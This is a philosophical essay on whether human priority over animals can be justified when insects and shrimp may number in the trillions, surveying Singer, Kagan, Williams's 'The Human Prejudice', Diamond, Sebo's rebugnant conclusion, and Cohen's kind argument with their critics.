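# Philosophical defences of special concern for humans, and whether they hold against very large numbers of animals

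## Human priority, ideal reflection and the problem of numbers

Human priority is the view that human interests deserve more weight than similar interests of other animals. Many people hold some form of it. They think that cruelty to animals is wrong, but also that a doctor who finds an injured hiker and an injured deer should treat the hiker first. Philosophers began to dispute the view in earnest in the 1970s, when Richard Ryder and Peter Singer compared it with racism, and for decades the debate was mostly about large, familiar animals in laboratories and on farms. But if insects and shrimp can suffer, the beings with a claim on human concern outnumber humans by many orders of magnitude, and even a tiny weight for each could add up to more than all human interests combined. A defender of human priority therefore has to give a reason for it and say whether that reason still holds when there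 are trillions of animals.

### Standing, status and speciesism

A being has moral standing if it counts morally at all, for its own sake. A pig has standing if its suffering gives people a reason to spare it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A car has no standing, though smashing one may wrong its owner. Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with standing counts. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, but the distinction is useful here because most parties to this dispute agree that animals have standing and disagree about their status.

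In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan distinguishes the two main positions. Unitarians hold that all beings with moral standing have the same moral status, so a given pain counts equally in a person and in a mouse. Believers in hierarchy hold that status comes in degrees and that the same harm matters more in some beings than in others. Kagan defends hierarchy and suspects that most people also believe animals count, but less than people do. He ranks beings by their psychological capacities, not by species as such, so his view also places some animals above others and allows for beings with a higher status than ours. He adds that this ranking does not excuse the way people now treat animals, which he calls a moral horror.

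Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 (Hopster, 2022, *Science and Speciesism*) and used it in a leaflet he circulated around Oxford. Singer took it up in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and defined it as a "prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species. That definition settles the moral question in advance, since nobody defends a prejudice under that name. Fjellstrom (2002), in *Specifying Speciesism*, wants to keep the word condemnatory and find another name for any favouring of humans that has a respectable defence. Others, such as Alan Holland, use it neutrally. The neutral sense suits an open inquiry better. In this sense, speciesism is giving members of some species more weight than members of others because of their species, and it may or may not be wrong.

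Speciesism also varies in strength. James Rachels, whose distinctions Fjellstrom reviews, called it radical when trivial human interests take priority over vital interests of animals. He called it mild when humans take priority only where the interests are comparable, as when someone must cause the same amount of pain to either a human or an animal. A successful defence of the mild form would not show that a diner's enjoyment of lobster takes priority over the lobster's life.

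### Larger interests, higher status and favouring one's own

Someone who says that humans come first may mean that humans have larger interests than animals, that humans have higher moral status, or that humans are permitted to favour their own kind. People often move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one usually isn't evidence for the others.

Critics of speciesism can accept that humans often have larger interests. Singer accepts this about death, writing in a passage that Hopster quotes that how great a loss death is depends on how far the being was aware of its existence over time and on the quality of the life ahead of it. Jeff McMahan argues that suffering, too, usually does more damage in a human life, because it can spoil more kinds of good, such as accomplishment and deep personal relations. A rescuer can save a woman before a rabbit because she has more to lose,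 such as forty years of plans and friendships, without ranking her higher in status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring unequal status from a much stronger reason to save one being than another.

To isolate the effect of status, we have to hold the interests equal. Suppose a burn hurts a woman and a dog equally, for the same length of time and with the same after-effects, and a vet has one dose of painkiller. A unitarian sees no reason in the two pains themselves to give it to the woman, while a believer in hierarchy thinks her pain matters more even though it feels no worse.

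Partiality is favouring some beings because of one's own tie to them, without claiming that they matter more in themselves. Parents who save their own child before a stranger's do not think that the stranger's child has a lower status. They have what philosophers call an agent-relative reason, which holds for a particular agent because of that agent's position or ties. Reasons that come from status hold for every moral agent, including, in the encyclopedia's example, an intelligent Martian. A Martian with no ties to anyone on Earth has reason to help the woman before the dog if humans have larger interests or higher status, but not if human priority is only partiality. In that case, the Martian could help the dog first without making a mistake.

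### Equal consideration and the overlap argument

Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests gives similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. It therefore rules out counting a pig's pain for less on the grounds that the pig cannot talk or reason. Singer built the principle on Jeremy Bentham's idea that each is to count for one and on Henry Sidgwick's remark that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. The principle does not require equal treatment. A dog has no use for a vote, so denying it one neglects none of its interests. The principle also does not imply that all lives are equally valuable.

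Fjellstrom objects that this is a narrow, utilitarian reading of equality, since it compares single interests rather than each individual's whole sum of interests. A person could believe that all beings with moral standing are equal and still reject Singer's version of equality. The principle also leaves open whether interests add up across individuals. Kagan points out that a unitarian can be a utilitarian, who sums pleasures and pains, or a deontologist, who forbids harming the innocent even when harming them would do more good. Tom Regan, the other leading figure in early animal ethics, rejected both speciesism and Singer's willingness to sacrifice the few for the many. Equal consideration therefore decides the case in favour of the insects only with a further premise that interests add up across individuals.

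Defenders of human priority often point to something that sets humans apart, such as reason, language or moral agency. A general reply, known as the overlap argument or the argument from marginal cases, is that there is no capacity that all humans have and all animals lack. Newborn babies can feel pain, but so can pigs. Perhaps no pig can deliberate morally, but neither can newborn babies or some adults with severe cognitive impairments. Bentham had the core of the argument in 1789, when he observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant.

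*The argument from species overlap*, a page by the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics, describes the resulting choice. Either humans who lack the chosen capacity deserve less consideration, as animals do, or sentience (the capacity for good and bad experiences) is enough for full respect. Animal Ethics chooses the second option. It also objects to the phrase "marginal cases", which it traces to a defender of speciesism. But either option is consistent with the argument, and some philosophers accept the first at least in part. Kagan accepts, with some softening, that the most severely impaired humans have a lower status than other people. Most non-philosophers reject both options, because they believe that infants and severely impaired people have full moral status and that most animals do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of the proposed grounds of moral status suggests that no existing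 theory has fully justified that combination.

Still, the argument applies only to theories that tie status to capacities an individual actually has. It does not refute the view that being human is itself a reason for special concern, since all humans and no other animals have that property. It may also fail against views that appeal to what is normal for a species or to what an individual could have been. Oscar Horta's *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* (2014) extends the challenge to defences based on special relations. This is a natural extension, since some humans have nobody who cares about them and some animals have somebody who does.

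The argument is also weaker for shrimp than for pigs. A newborn baby reasons no better than a pig, but it is far from clear that any conscious human has a mental life as slight as a shrimp's. A threshold set at a modest richness of feeling might include every conscious human and many vertebrates but exclude insects. This threshold would give humans no priority over pigs, but it would rule out most of the animals that make the numbers so large.

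### What reflection could show

The fact that most people put humans first is weak evidence that they should, because their attitudes to animals come partly from habit, appetite and ignorance. A better test is whether they would still put humans first after ideal reflection, which is thinking that has corrected factual error, inconsistency and bias. This test has two main versions.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described a method called reflective equilibrium. One starts from considered judgements, those made calmly and with confidence, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, one revises whichever seems less credible after thought, and continues until they all fit together. Any judgement or principle can be revised. A person who is sure that the doctor should help the hiker before the deer, and who also finds Singer's principle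 compelling, may have to qualify one of them, or may discover that the hiker has more at stake. Kagan works in much this way when he compares the strengths and weaknesses of rival views and tentatively accepts the most attractive one overall, expecting even that one to have some troubling implications.

Rawls also set aside judgements that people make when they stand to gain from the answer. This creates a difficulty for the judgement that humans come first, because every human who makes it belongs to the group that gains. Excluding all such judgements would leave almost nothing to reason from, but giving them full weight would ignore an obvious source of bias.

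The other version starts from a person's desires or values and keeps those the person would still hold with better information. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they had all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a fully coherent set of desires.

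Saying that human priority "survives reflection" can mean three things. Reflection might require it, so that everyone who thought well enough would put humans first, and a person who gave shrimp equal weight would be making a mistake. Reflection might only permit it, so that two people could both think flawlessly even though only one favoured humans. Or reflection might merely fail to remove it, as when a man who grew up disgusted by insects learns all of entomology and stays disgusted, though nothing he learned gives him a reason to be.

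How much these differences matter depends on the theory and on the practical question. For Brandt, a desire is rational as long as it survives reflection. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires, so on his view the persistence of one person's attitude proves very little. A permission to favour humans would be enough for someone deciding where to donate. It would be a weak basis for criticising a neighbour who gives to insects, or for a law that binds people who have reflected just as well and reached a different conclusion.

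### The rebugnant conclusion

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, examines what classical utilitarianism implies about very large numbers of small animals. He chooses utilitarianism for simplicity and says that most people should act on a more pluralist theory in practice. He assumes that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, that a world is better the more total pleasure and the less total pain it contains, and that the right act is the one that does the most good. His empirical assumptions are that nobody can currently rule out that insects, or even microbes, are sentient, that animals with bigger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare, and that what people should do also depends on what they can change and the side effects of changing it.

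The title plays on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", a puzzle about populations. Sebo's version begins with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, because almost nobody would notice the lost unit and the total nearly doubles. By the same reasoning, four million people with 999,998 units each are better still. Each further step doubles the population and takes one unit from each person, so the total keeps nearly doubling until the last few steps. The series ends with a gigantic population whose members have one unit of pleasure each, and a utilitarian has to call it far better than the million flourishing people at the start.

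Sebo then replaces the enormous human population with ants. The rebugnant conclusion is that if utilitarians must choose between creating a human population and an ant population, and the ants would enjoy more pleasure in total, they should create the ants, other things being equal. This is in one respect more troubling than Parfit's repugnant conclusion, because the insects already exist, whereas the size of the population at the end of Parfit's series is a number with some 300,000 digits, and no world could hold it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ insects, enough to outweigh humanity even if each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain.

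Strictly, the conclusion is about which beings to bring into existence, so someone could avoid it by denying any duty to create happy creatures. But interests can also be summed across animals that already exist. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or one's neighbour. If the ants' interests add up to more than the neighbour's, summing them favours saving the ants. The general worry is about numbers-dominated priorities, meaning priorities set by the summed interests of very numerous small animals, even against serious human interests. Sebo thinks that not only utilitarians face this problem, since any theory with a duty to help others or to avoid harming them needs an answer for cases where a few large animals and many small ones compete for help.

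Sebo accepts the rebugnant conclusion in theory but gives reasons for not acting on it yet. People know how to give humans decent lives but have little idea how to do so for insects, most of which have huge numbers of offspring that die young. Putting insects first now could also weaken humanity, whose survival may determine how many sentient beings exist in the distant future and how well they live. Finally, insects' lives may contain more pain than pleasure. If so, the advice would be reversed but would still depend on the numbers, because a policy that led to fewer insects would be good to that extent.

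Sebo rightly calls the points about know-how and side effects plausible but not decisive. We can learn more about insect welfare, which would weaken the first point. The appeal to humanity's long-run role protects humans largely as a means to the welfare of later beings, rather than because they matter more. Neither point therefore defends any of the claims of human priority distinguished above. Sebo guesses that utilitarians need not prioritise creating small animals in the near future, but that they should already count effects on them when judging farming, deforestation or development.

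One can instead reject a premise. Sebo's options are to deny that human and ant welfare are comparable, that the greatest total is best, or that people must always do what is best. He prefers to keep the premises and distrust the sense that the conclusion is absurd, because self-interest, speciesism and a poor feel for large numbers would make it seem absurd even if it were true. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a reader could just as well treat the absurdity as a fixed point and infer that something in the premises is wrong, though they disagree with each other about whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. In Rawls's terms, this is a conflict between a principle and a judgement. Sebo's explanation of the judgement weakens it without showing it to be false, since bias can also favour true beliefs.

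### Discounts and blocks

A defence of human priority can respond to very large numbers of animals with either a discount or a block. A discount reduces the weight of animal interests by a finite factor. If a shrimp's pain counts for a thousandth of a similar human pain, the pain of 1,001 shrimp outweighs that of one human. A block is a rule under which no number of certain animal interests can outweigh certain human interests. Under such a rule, a person's life would come before relief from mild discomfort for any number of shrimp.

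A defence of human priority can pass the test of reflection without settling whether that priority is absolute or can be outweighed by large enough numbers. A person might be right to put one human before one shrimp, or before a thousand, and still have no answer about a trillion. Even a very strong protection need not be absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes full moral status as including an extremely strong reason against killing or otherwise interfering with a being, but allows that the lives of a very large number of others might override it.

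## Being human as a basic ethical reason

The simplest defence of human priority is that being human is itself a reason for special concern, with no further reason behind it. The overlap argument does not affect this view. The view's best-known defender is the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who gave a lecture on it near the end of his life, published after his death as *The Human Prejudice* (2006). The title takes the word "prejudice" from critics of the attitude Williams wanted to defend.

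### Important to us

Williams starts from an old belief that human beings have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance admirers of humanity thought this importance was high. Luther thought humans were wretched and fallen, but that their fall mattered enormously to God. Williams finds the same belief in modern people who feel that human life is absurd because the universe is so large. They think humanity has failed a test of cosmic significance. Williams thinks there is no such test, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or trivial. Human life can matter only from our own point of view, unless we one day meet other creatures whose opinion we could respect.

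Some critics say that anyone who favours humans must believe that humans are more important than other creatures in absolute terms. Williams replies that people who favour humans need only think that humans are more important to them, which is unsurprising because they are human themselves.

This reply is sound, but it helps the critics just as much. Teaching notes from the College of Charleston, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, point out that people who side with animals also judge from a human point of view. Someone who thinks a pig's pain matters as much as their own doesn't have to claim that it matters equally from a cosmic point of view. If no such point of view exists, neither side can appeal to it, and we still have to find out which side is right.

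### A reason with nothing behind it

Critics also say that a preference without a reason is just a prejudice. Williams answers that people already have a reason: "it's a human being". If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like. In his view, this preference differs from racism, whose defenders usually had to invent further reasons when challenged.

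Williams doubts that people who treat being human as a reason are relying on facts about what humans can do, such as speak, write literature and build on earlier technology. He asks whether someone who uses insecticide has to claim that it is simply better for humans to flourish than for insects to. The spread and variety of insects are as spectacular as anything in evolution, so even if it made sense to say that one kind of animal simply ought to flourish, it would not be obvious that it should be ours. Williams thinks that saying we care more about culture than about what insects do is only another way of favouring what is human.

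Williams makes the same point about personhood. Singer and Helga Kuhse hold that killing a human is usually more serious than killing an animal because of the capacities that make a being a person, such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy. On their view, we have to look at each individual's actual capacities. Williams asks why these "fancy properties" should be morally relevant when being human is not. If they are relevant because we value them, then we also value being human. If they are relevant because the world is simply better with persons in it, this again relies on the belief in cosmic importance.

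The Charleston notes suggest that someone could value complex culture wherever it occurs, and so rank animals with culture above animals without it. Humans came up with this standard, but it doesn't mention humans, and it explains a preference in a way that "it's human" does not. Williams shows that every justification has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't follow that every stopping place is equally good.

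The notes also contain an objection to the fire example. If we learned that the only person inside was in a permanent vegetative state, we would not send everything we had. This suggests that when we hear "a human being" we assume a lot about what that human can still experience and lose. Williams could reply that a reason can be outweighed, or count for less in some cases, and still be a reason. But in that case the example gives less support to the idea that being human alone explains our response.

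### The ideal observer

Singer is a utilitarian who does not think that personhood is good from the point of view of the universe. Williams takes him to believe, very roughly, that only the amount of suffering matters in the end, and therefore asks what could make equal concern for all suffering the correct attitude.

Many utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer, an imaginary judge whom the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952 as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In the version Williams discusses, the observer is also benevolent, takes on all the suffering in the world equally, and wants as little of it as possible. Ordinary compassion weakens with distance, whether of space, family, nation or species. The observer is supposed to show what compassion would be like if it did not weaken.

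Williams first asks how the observer's outlook should guide human action. The observer would take on all the suffering that animals cause one another, which is a great deal, so people would seem to have a duty to police nature. Utilitarians usually reply that people's time is better spent elsewhere, but Williams thinks this reply covers up a more basic sense that the idea is crazy. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, a defence of Williams, contrasts this reaction with that of McMahan, who is inclined to accept that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out. Philosophers disagree about whether such conclusions are absurd or surprising but true, so the objection is unlikely to move anyone who does not already share Williams's reaction.

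In his other, more original objection, Williams imagines taking on all the suffering that creatures are undergoing at a given moment, each instance as vivid and as closely tied to action as one's own pain. Even a few seconds of this, he says, would be "an unendurable nightmare", and anyone who understood it and acted on it would destroy the planet if they could, along with any other planet that contained as much suffering. He concludes that the observer is no guide to how people should live. He thinks our inability to care equally about all suffering is a condition of our existence and our sanity, not a prejudice.

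Singer replied in *Peter Singer Under Fire* (2009), and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu in *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2010). Both say the argument works only against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and need not promote happiness. An observer who took on happiness as well as suffering would want to end the world only if it contained more suffering than happiness. Singer adds that he has never been a negative utilitarian.

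Grau thinks that Williams chose the simplest version of the observer for convenience and that his objection applies to the other versions too. An observer who resembled us at all would be in such torment that the world's pleasures would be little consolation. Grau compares this with *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would make all of humanity happy in the end if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says no. Grau grants that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that exists.

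Williams is probably right about the psychology, since nobody could feel all that suffering and then calmly compare totals. But torment also impairs judgement. A surgeon who felt every cut could not operate, but this would not show that the operation was wrong. An observer could know how bad each pain is without feeling it, and Firth's observer is dispassionate by definition. Williams's argument therefore counts against unlimited sympathy as a guide to action, but it does not refute impartial judgement.

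The argument still matters for ideal reflection, because it shows that an idealised version of a person can be too different from that person to have any authority. A person could go through the kind of reflection that Rawls or Smith describes and still be recognisably human. Brandt's test is closer to what Williams attacks, because it relies on vivid exposure to the facts. A man who vividly imagined a trillion shrimp dying one after another might stop preferring humans, but the experience might also drive him insane, and then we could learn little from his change of preference.

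Williams allows that people can reflect on their sympathy, wonder and disgust and change them to some extent. In a late interview quoted in Russell's *Bernard Williams: Ethics from a Human Point of View*, he said he aimed to make some sense of ethics rather than throw it out for lack of "an idealized version".

The appeal to an ideal observer is also circular, regardless of how much anyone could endure, if we define the observer as someone who takes on all suffering equally, whatever the species. That definition already assumes equal consideration, so we learn nothing new when the observer rejects human priority.

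### The benevolent aliens

Animals cannot ask humans to justify themselves, so humans will always have to act on animals' behalf. Williams says that the only moral question about animals is therefore how humans should treat them. He imagines that aliens arrive to see what would change if another species could ask humans for a justification.

He thinks that if the aliens want to eat us, we should defend ourselves, and that it would be crazy to debate their rights. The hard case is if they are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability and injustice, so they plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to collaborate, while others want to resist and tell people to stand up for humanity, much as a small nation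 might resist assimilation by a larger one.

Williams says that the resisters are appealing to loyalty to, or identity with, one's species. He takes this as the story's main lesson because he thinks we already rely on the same idea whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We rarely have to spell it out, since no other animal on Earth can argue from its own species membership.

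Williams then makes the case harder by supposing that the aliens study our history and conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. A person who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. If she hesitated, she could not rule out that her hesitation was another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

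Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would decide to remove humanity, but thinks that if the judge were correct, we should reject the tribal instinct to resist. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resistance, as it sometimes gives a person more reason to abandon a moral duty than to fulfil it. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether an impartial morality could justify resistance. Grau also quotes Savulescu's concession that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

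However, people could resist the aliens without appealing to loyalty. They could hold, as Regan would, that it is wrong to kill the innocent even when the world would be better without them. Any rational being, including the aliens, could accept that principle. It applies regardless of species, so it would protect pigs from humans as well as humans from aliens. The alien case is therefore a problem for those who care only about the best outcome, and it may reveal a loyalty that many people have, but it doesn't show that only this loyalty could justify resistance.

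Very large numbers of insects could create the same problem without aliens. Suppose a utilitarian worked out that the world's insects would gain more from the end of humanity than humans would lose. She would be under the same pressure as the collaborators, and someone who would resist the aliens out of loyalty could resist her conclusion too. But Williams recognises that loyalty to a group often comes with lies about outsiders, coercion and violence. He grants that opponents of speciesism "quite often have a point" about particular policies towards animals, because some of this carries over to how people express loyalty to humanity.

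### Diamond on why we do not eat our dead

The American philosopher Cora Diamond had defended the moral importance of being human long before Williams's lecture. Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, writes as a vegetarian who thinks the usual arguments for vegetarianism are bad. Singer and Regan start from animals' interests or rights and ask why we treat humans with similar capacities so differently. Diamond replies that we do not eat our amputated limbs or our dead, even people who died in car accidents and whose flesh would be perfectly good. An unwillingness to kill or hurt people does not explain this. People would be distressed to think that someone might eat them after death, but only because of what they already think it is to eat a dead person.

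She adds that a vegetarian who objects only to killing and suffering should be willing to eat a cow killed by lightning. If he also thinks that eating meat is morally equivalent to eating human flesh, he has to say that only squeamishness stops us from eating people who die the same way.

Diamond's other examples include names and funerals. People hold a funeral for a child who lived two days but not for a puppy, and the child's mental capacities do not explain the difference. Diamond thinks we come to have the idea of a human being partly through practices such as naming children, burying the dead and recognising duties to one another. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to suppose that we first find out what human beings are and then work out how to treat them. Eating meat is another such practice, since children learn the difference between people and animals partly by sitting at a table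 where people eat animals.

Diamond raises the objection that this could also justify slavery, because children in a slave society learn from daily life who is a master and who is a slave. She says that she is not yet trying to justify anything, and later argues that slaveholders do, in a way, recognise slaves as human. For example, a slaveholder might think a neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but would think him mad for freeing his cows.

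For animals she proposes the idea of a fellow creature. People who feed birds in winter, or who insist on giving a hunted animal a sporting chance, extend to animals ways of thinking that began with humans, such as charity and fairness. She thinks a vegetarian should appeal to these responses. If he tries to get rid of the difference between humans and animals, he undermines his own appeal, because he is asking his listeners to act as human beings with obligations, and no other animal has obligations.

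Forty years later, Diamond (2018) defended Williams in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*. She argues that critics including Singer and McMahan misunderstood his essay, and she connects it with his criticisms of moral theory. Williams makes such a criticism in the essay when he calls it an illusion that some standard from outside human life could approve some of our concerns and condemn others.

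Diamond's examples are good evidence that people value humans in ways that have little to do with mental capacities, but they are less useful when the interests of humans and animals conflict. Our refusal to eat other people does no harm to pigs, and the custom of burying infants doesn't help us decide how to divide money between a children's hospital and a campaign against cages for hens. The idea of a fellow creature also gives little guidance about the most numerous animals. It is much easier to see a titmouse, Diamond's example, as a fellow creature than a shrimp. Diamond says that people sometimes use the word "vermin" to exclude animals from the class of fellow creatures. She also admits that her approach cannot persuade someone who has no such response to animals at all, so it cannot help a person who feels nothing for insects decide whether that is a mistake.

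### Whether the argument depends on Williams's theory of reasons

Williams is also known for internalism about reasons, the general theory that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have. Externalists think some reasons exist whatever a person's motivations are.

Savulescu believes that the defence of human priority rests on internalism, the view that our reasons depend on what we care about, and that both fail. If internalism is true, he says, then parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them, and "anything goes". In his view, the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we disapprove of pain.

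Grau replies that this makes internalism sound cruder than it is. Williams counts loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things among a person's motivations, and people can revise these through deliberation and imagination. Indifferent parents might well be able to come to care about their children this way, and if so, they have a reason to care.

Grau also thinks that the dispute is largely beside the point, because even if external reasons exist, there could be an external reason for humans to care about humanity. Savulescu appeals to what people do, rather than arguing that the capacities of persons give us external reasons and that being human does not. Doctors withdraw feeding tubes from patients in a persistent vegetative state, and he takes this to show that we value persons and not humans as such. Grau doubts that withdrawing a tube shows this, and points out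 that our practices also include not eating the dead, which is Diamond's example.

Grau is right that one can defend human priority without internalism. But Williams's claim that his opponents' values have no firmer foundation than his own does seem to need internalism or something close to it. If pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whatever they care about, then concern for suffering has a firmer foundation than loyalty. A defender of human priority would have to show that being human gives reasons in the same way. That would be difficult for someone who says that no further reason supports "it's a human being", because anyone who has been in pain has some idea of what is bad about it, while the special importance of being human is what is in dispute.

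If internalism is true, Williams's claim is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion. A woman with a deep loyalty to humanity has a reason to put humans first. Another woman may deliberate just as well and find that she cares as much about shrimp as about people, and internalism gives no ground for saying that she has overlooked a reason. Grau says that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one, and loyalty to humanity may be so deep that nearly everyone has it. Nearly everyone would then be permitted, on reflection, to put humans first, but the rest would not be required to.

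### Is the tie to one's species arbitrary or weak?

Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary. He says being human is just a matter of being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes, and that neither is important in itself. He imagines finding out that half of the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter to us.

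Grau answers that Williams means the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and already includes values. In that sense the silicon people would be human too, which deals with the example. But if calling someone human already implies that we should treat her in certain ways, her being human cannot be an independent reason for treating her in those ways.

In *Bernard Williams: A Reminiscence*, McMahan recalls that Williams, his doctoral supervisor, was always disparaging about vegetarians. McMahan assumed that Williams had good arguments and was disappointed when he finally read the essay. His criticism is more practical. He accepts that a special tie, such as a father's to his child, can strengthen a person's reason to help someone. But the father's reason not to kill a stranger is not much weaker than his reason not to kill his child. In the same way, a shared species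 might give us more reason to help a severely impaired human than to help an animal with similar capacities, but it would not make tormenting or killing the animal much less wrong.

McMahan adds that the strength of a tie depends on how significant the relationship is. He thinks we have hardly more reason to help a stranger from our own country than one from another. He puts parenthood at the strong end of the scale and shared species at the weak end, along with shared race.

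McMahan's point about harming limits what Williams's essay can justify, though it conflicts with the essay less than he suggests. He assumes that Williams wanted to defend meat-eating and similar practices, which may be true of the man he knew, but the essay doesn't say that people may harm animals as they now do. McMahan is less convincing about the strength of the tie between humans, because he ranks it without arguing for the ranking, and Williams's readers are likely to rank it higher. If McMahan is right about harming, loyalty to humans could justify giving to a hospital before a shrimp charity, but it could not excuse cruelty on a shrimp farm.

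### How much being human counts

Williams never says how much weight humans should get against animals. He thinks concern for animals is part of a human outlook, and he quotes a dictionary definition of "humane" that includes tenderness towards "the lower animals". He says we have reasons to extend our sympathies to other animals, so far as they are in our power. Grau, who finds the case against factory farming utterly convincing, explicitly separates the claim that being human counts morally from claims about when and how much it counts. He allows that in some circumstances an animal could have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

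This makes the view easier to accept, but it also means that someone could accept all of it and still think either that a thousand pigs outweigh one person or that no number of pigs could. Williams's attack on the ideal observer may give some reason to doubt that we should add up suffering across animals at all, but he gives no rule for how much the numbers count. In the insecticide example, a farmer who sprays her wheat can say that the crop will feed people, and on Williams's view she does not have to prove that people are better than insects. But he does not say whether this reason would still be enough if the spray killed ten billion insects painfully and made bread only slightly cheaper.

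## Species membership as a ground of moral status

Williams defended a reason that humans have for favouring one another. Other philosophers make the stronger claim that belonging to the human species gives every human a higher moral status than any animal. If they are right, an intelligent Martian would have to respect that status too. The claim is attractive mainly because it extends this status to humans whose mental capacities are no greater than a pig's, who are the counterexamples to capacity-based views in the overlap argument.

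### Steinbock's reply to Singer

An early reply to *Animal Liberation* shows why defenders of human priority might turn from capacities to species. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, agrees with Singer that nothing can justify ignoring an animal's suffering, but denies that we must count it equally with similar human suffering. On Singer's view, she says, feeding starving children before starving dogs is like a Catholic charity feeding hungry Catholics first, which is a permissible way of looking after one's own. She replies that we would admire the charity if it fed all children, first come, first served, but would feel differently about someone who applied that policy to children and dogs. She doesn't think this is just fondness for our species, because a woman might love her dog far more than a child she doesn't know and still feel obliged to feed the child first.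 Steinbock admits that such feelings don't settle the matter. Huckleberry Finn, for example, felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he was right to help.

Steinbock seeks to justify humans' privileged position by their capacities. Humans are responsible for their actions, can help someone simply because they recognise that pain is bad whoever feels it, and want to pursue purposes of their own. We cannot reason with rats about the injustice of invading a house and biting the children. The privileged position requires only a minimum level of intelligence, so cleverer people do not outrank others. Steinbock also argues that human suffering matters more because people need to be free of it to live a fully human life. A unitarian can accept this argument, because it gives humans larger interests rather than higher status.

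Steinbock then considers humans who have less capacity for reasoning and responsibility than a chimpanzee. She doubts that anyone will find a concrete, morally relevant difference that would justify experimenting on the chimpanzee instead. She appeals to sympathy, noting that severely impaired people depend on our care, as most animals do not, and that we can think "That could be me" about them but not about a monkey. She admits that her horror at experiments on severely impaired people "may not be a moral emotion". Her argument therefore gives most humans a higher status but bases special concern for the rest on other people's feelings.

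### The kind argument

The kind argument tries to fill this gap. Its best-known version comes from the American philosopher Carl Cohen's defence of medical research on animals, *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986). Cohen describes a right as a claim that one party may exercise against another. He thinks rights arise only among beings who can make moral claims on each other, which requires grasping a moral rule and applying it even against one's own interest. He argues that animals cannot do this and so have no rights, but that people still have obligations to them. He says he owes his dog exercise and veterinary care although the dog has no right to either, much as he may owe his son college fees to which the son has no right.

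Like animals, comatose people and some people with brain damage cannot apply moral rules. Cohen replies that "the issue is one of kind", so humans should not be tested one by one for the capacity for moral judgement. Humans who cannot make moral judgements still belong to a kind whose members naturally can.

Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, separates two arguments. The inclusive argument is that any individual of a kind that has the capacity for free moral judgement has rights, and that every human is of such a kind. The exclusive argument is that any individual of a kind that lacks this capacity has no rights, and that every animal is of such a kind. If the inclusive argument works, a child with irreparable brain damage has the same basic rights as her surgeon, which is more than Steinbock could show, and the Martian would also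 have to respect those rights.

But every individual belongs to many kinds. A dog and a professor are both sentient beings, and many sentient beings make moral judgements, so Nobis asks why the dog doesn't get rights by belonging to that kind. Professors are also things on Earth, most of which have no moral capacities, so the same reasoning could deny professors rights. He adds that people don't usually acquire a property because others in their group have it. A student who has failed every exam does not pass the course because her classmates did, and a man visiting a friend in prison does not become a convict because most people there are convicts.

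Cohen could answer that a species, unlike a class of students, sets a standard for its members. We call a man blind if he cannot see, but we don't say that of an oak tree. Nobody thinks a dog is a defective sentient being because it can't keep promises. This may explain why species is a less arbitrary choice than "thing on Earth". But it supports the judgement that a human without the capacity has an impairment, not that he has the status that goes with the capacity. A blind man, for example, may be owed help because of his blindness, but he is not owed a pilot's licence.

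McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, criticises the argument's appeal to human nature. Its defenders pick a capacity that obviously matters, such as moral judgement, and credit it to individuals who lack it, because it belongs to human nature. They do not claim that human genes or ancestry confer status, since they would then have no need to mention moral judgement. McMahan objects that a feature most members share, but which membership doesn't require, is not part of each member's nature.

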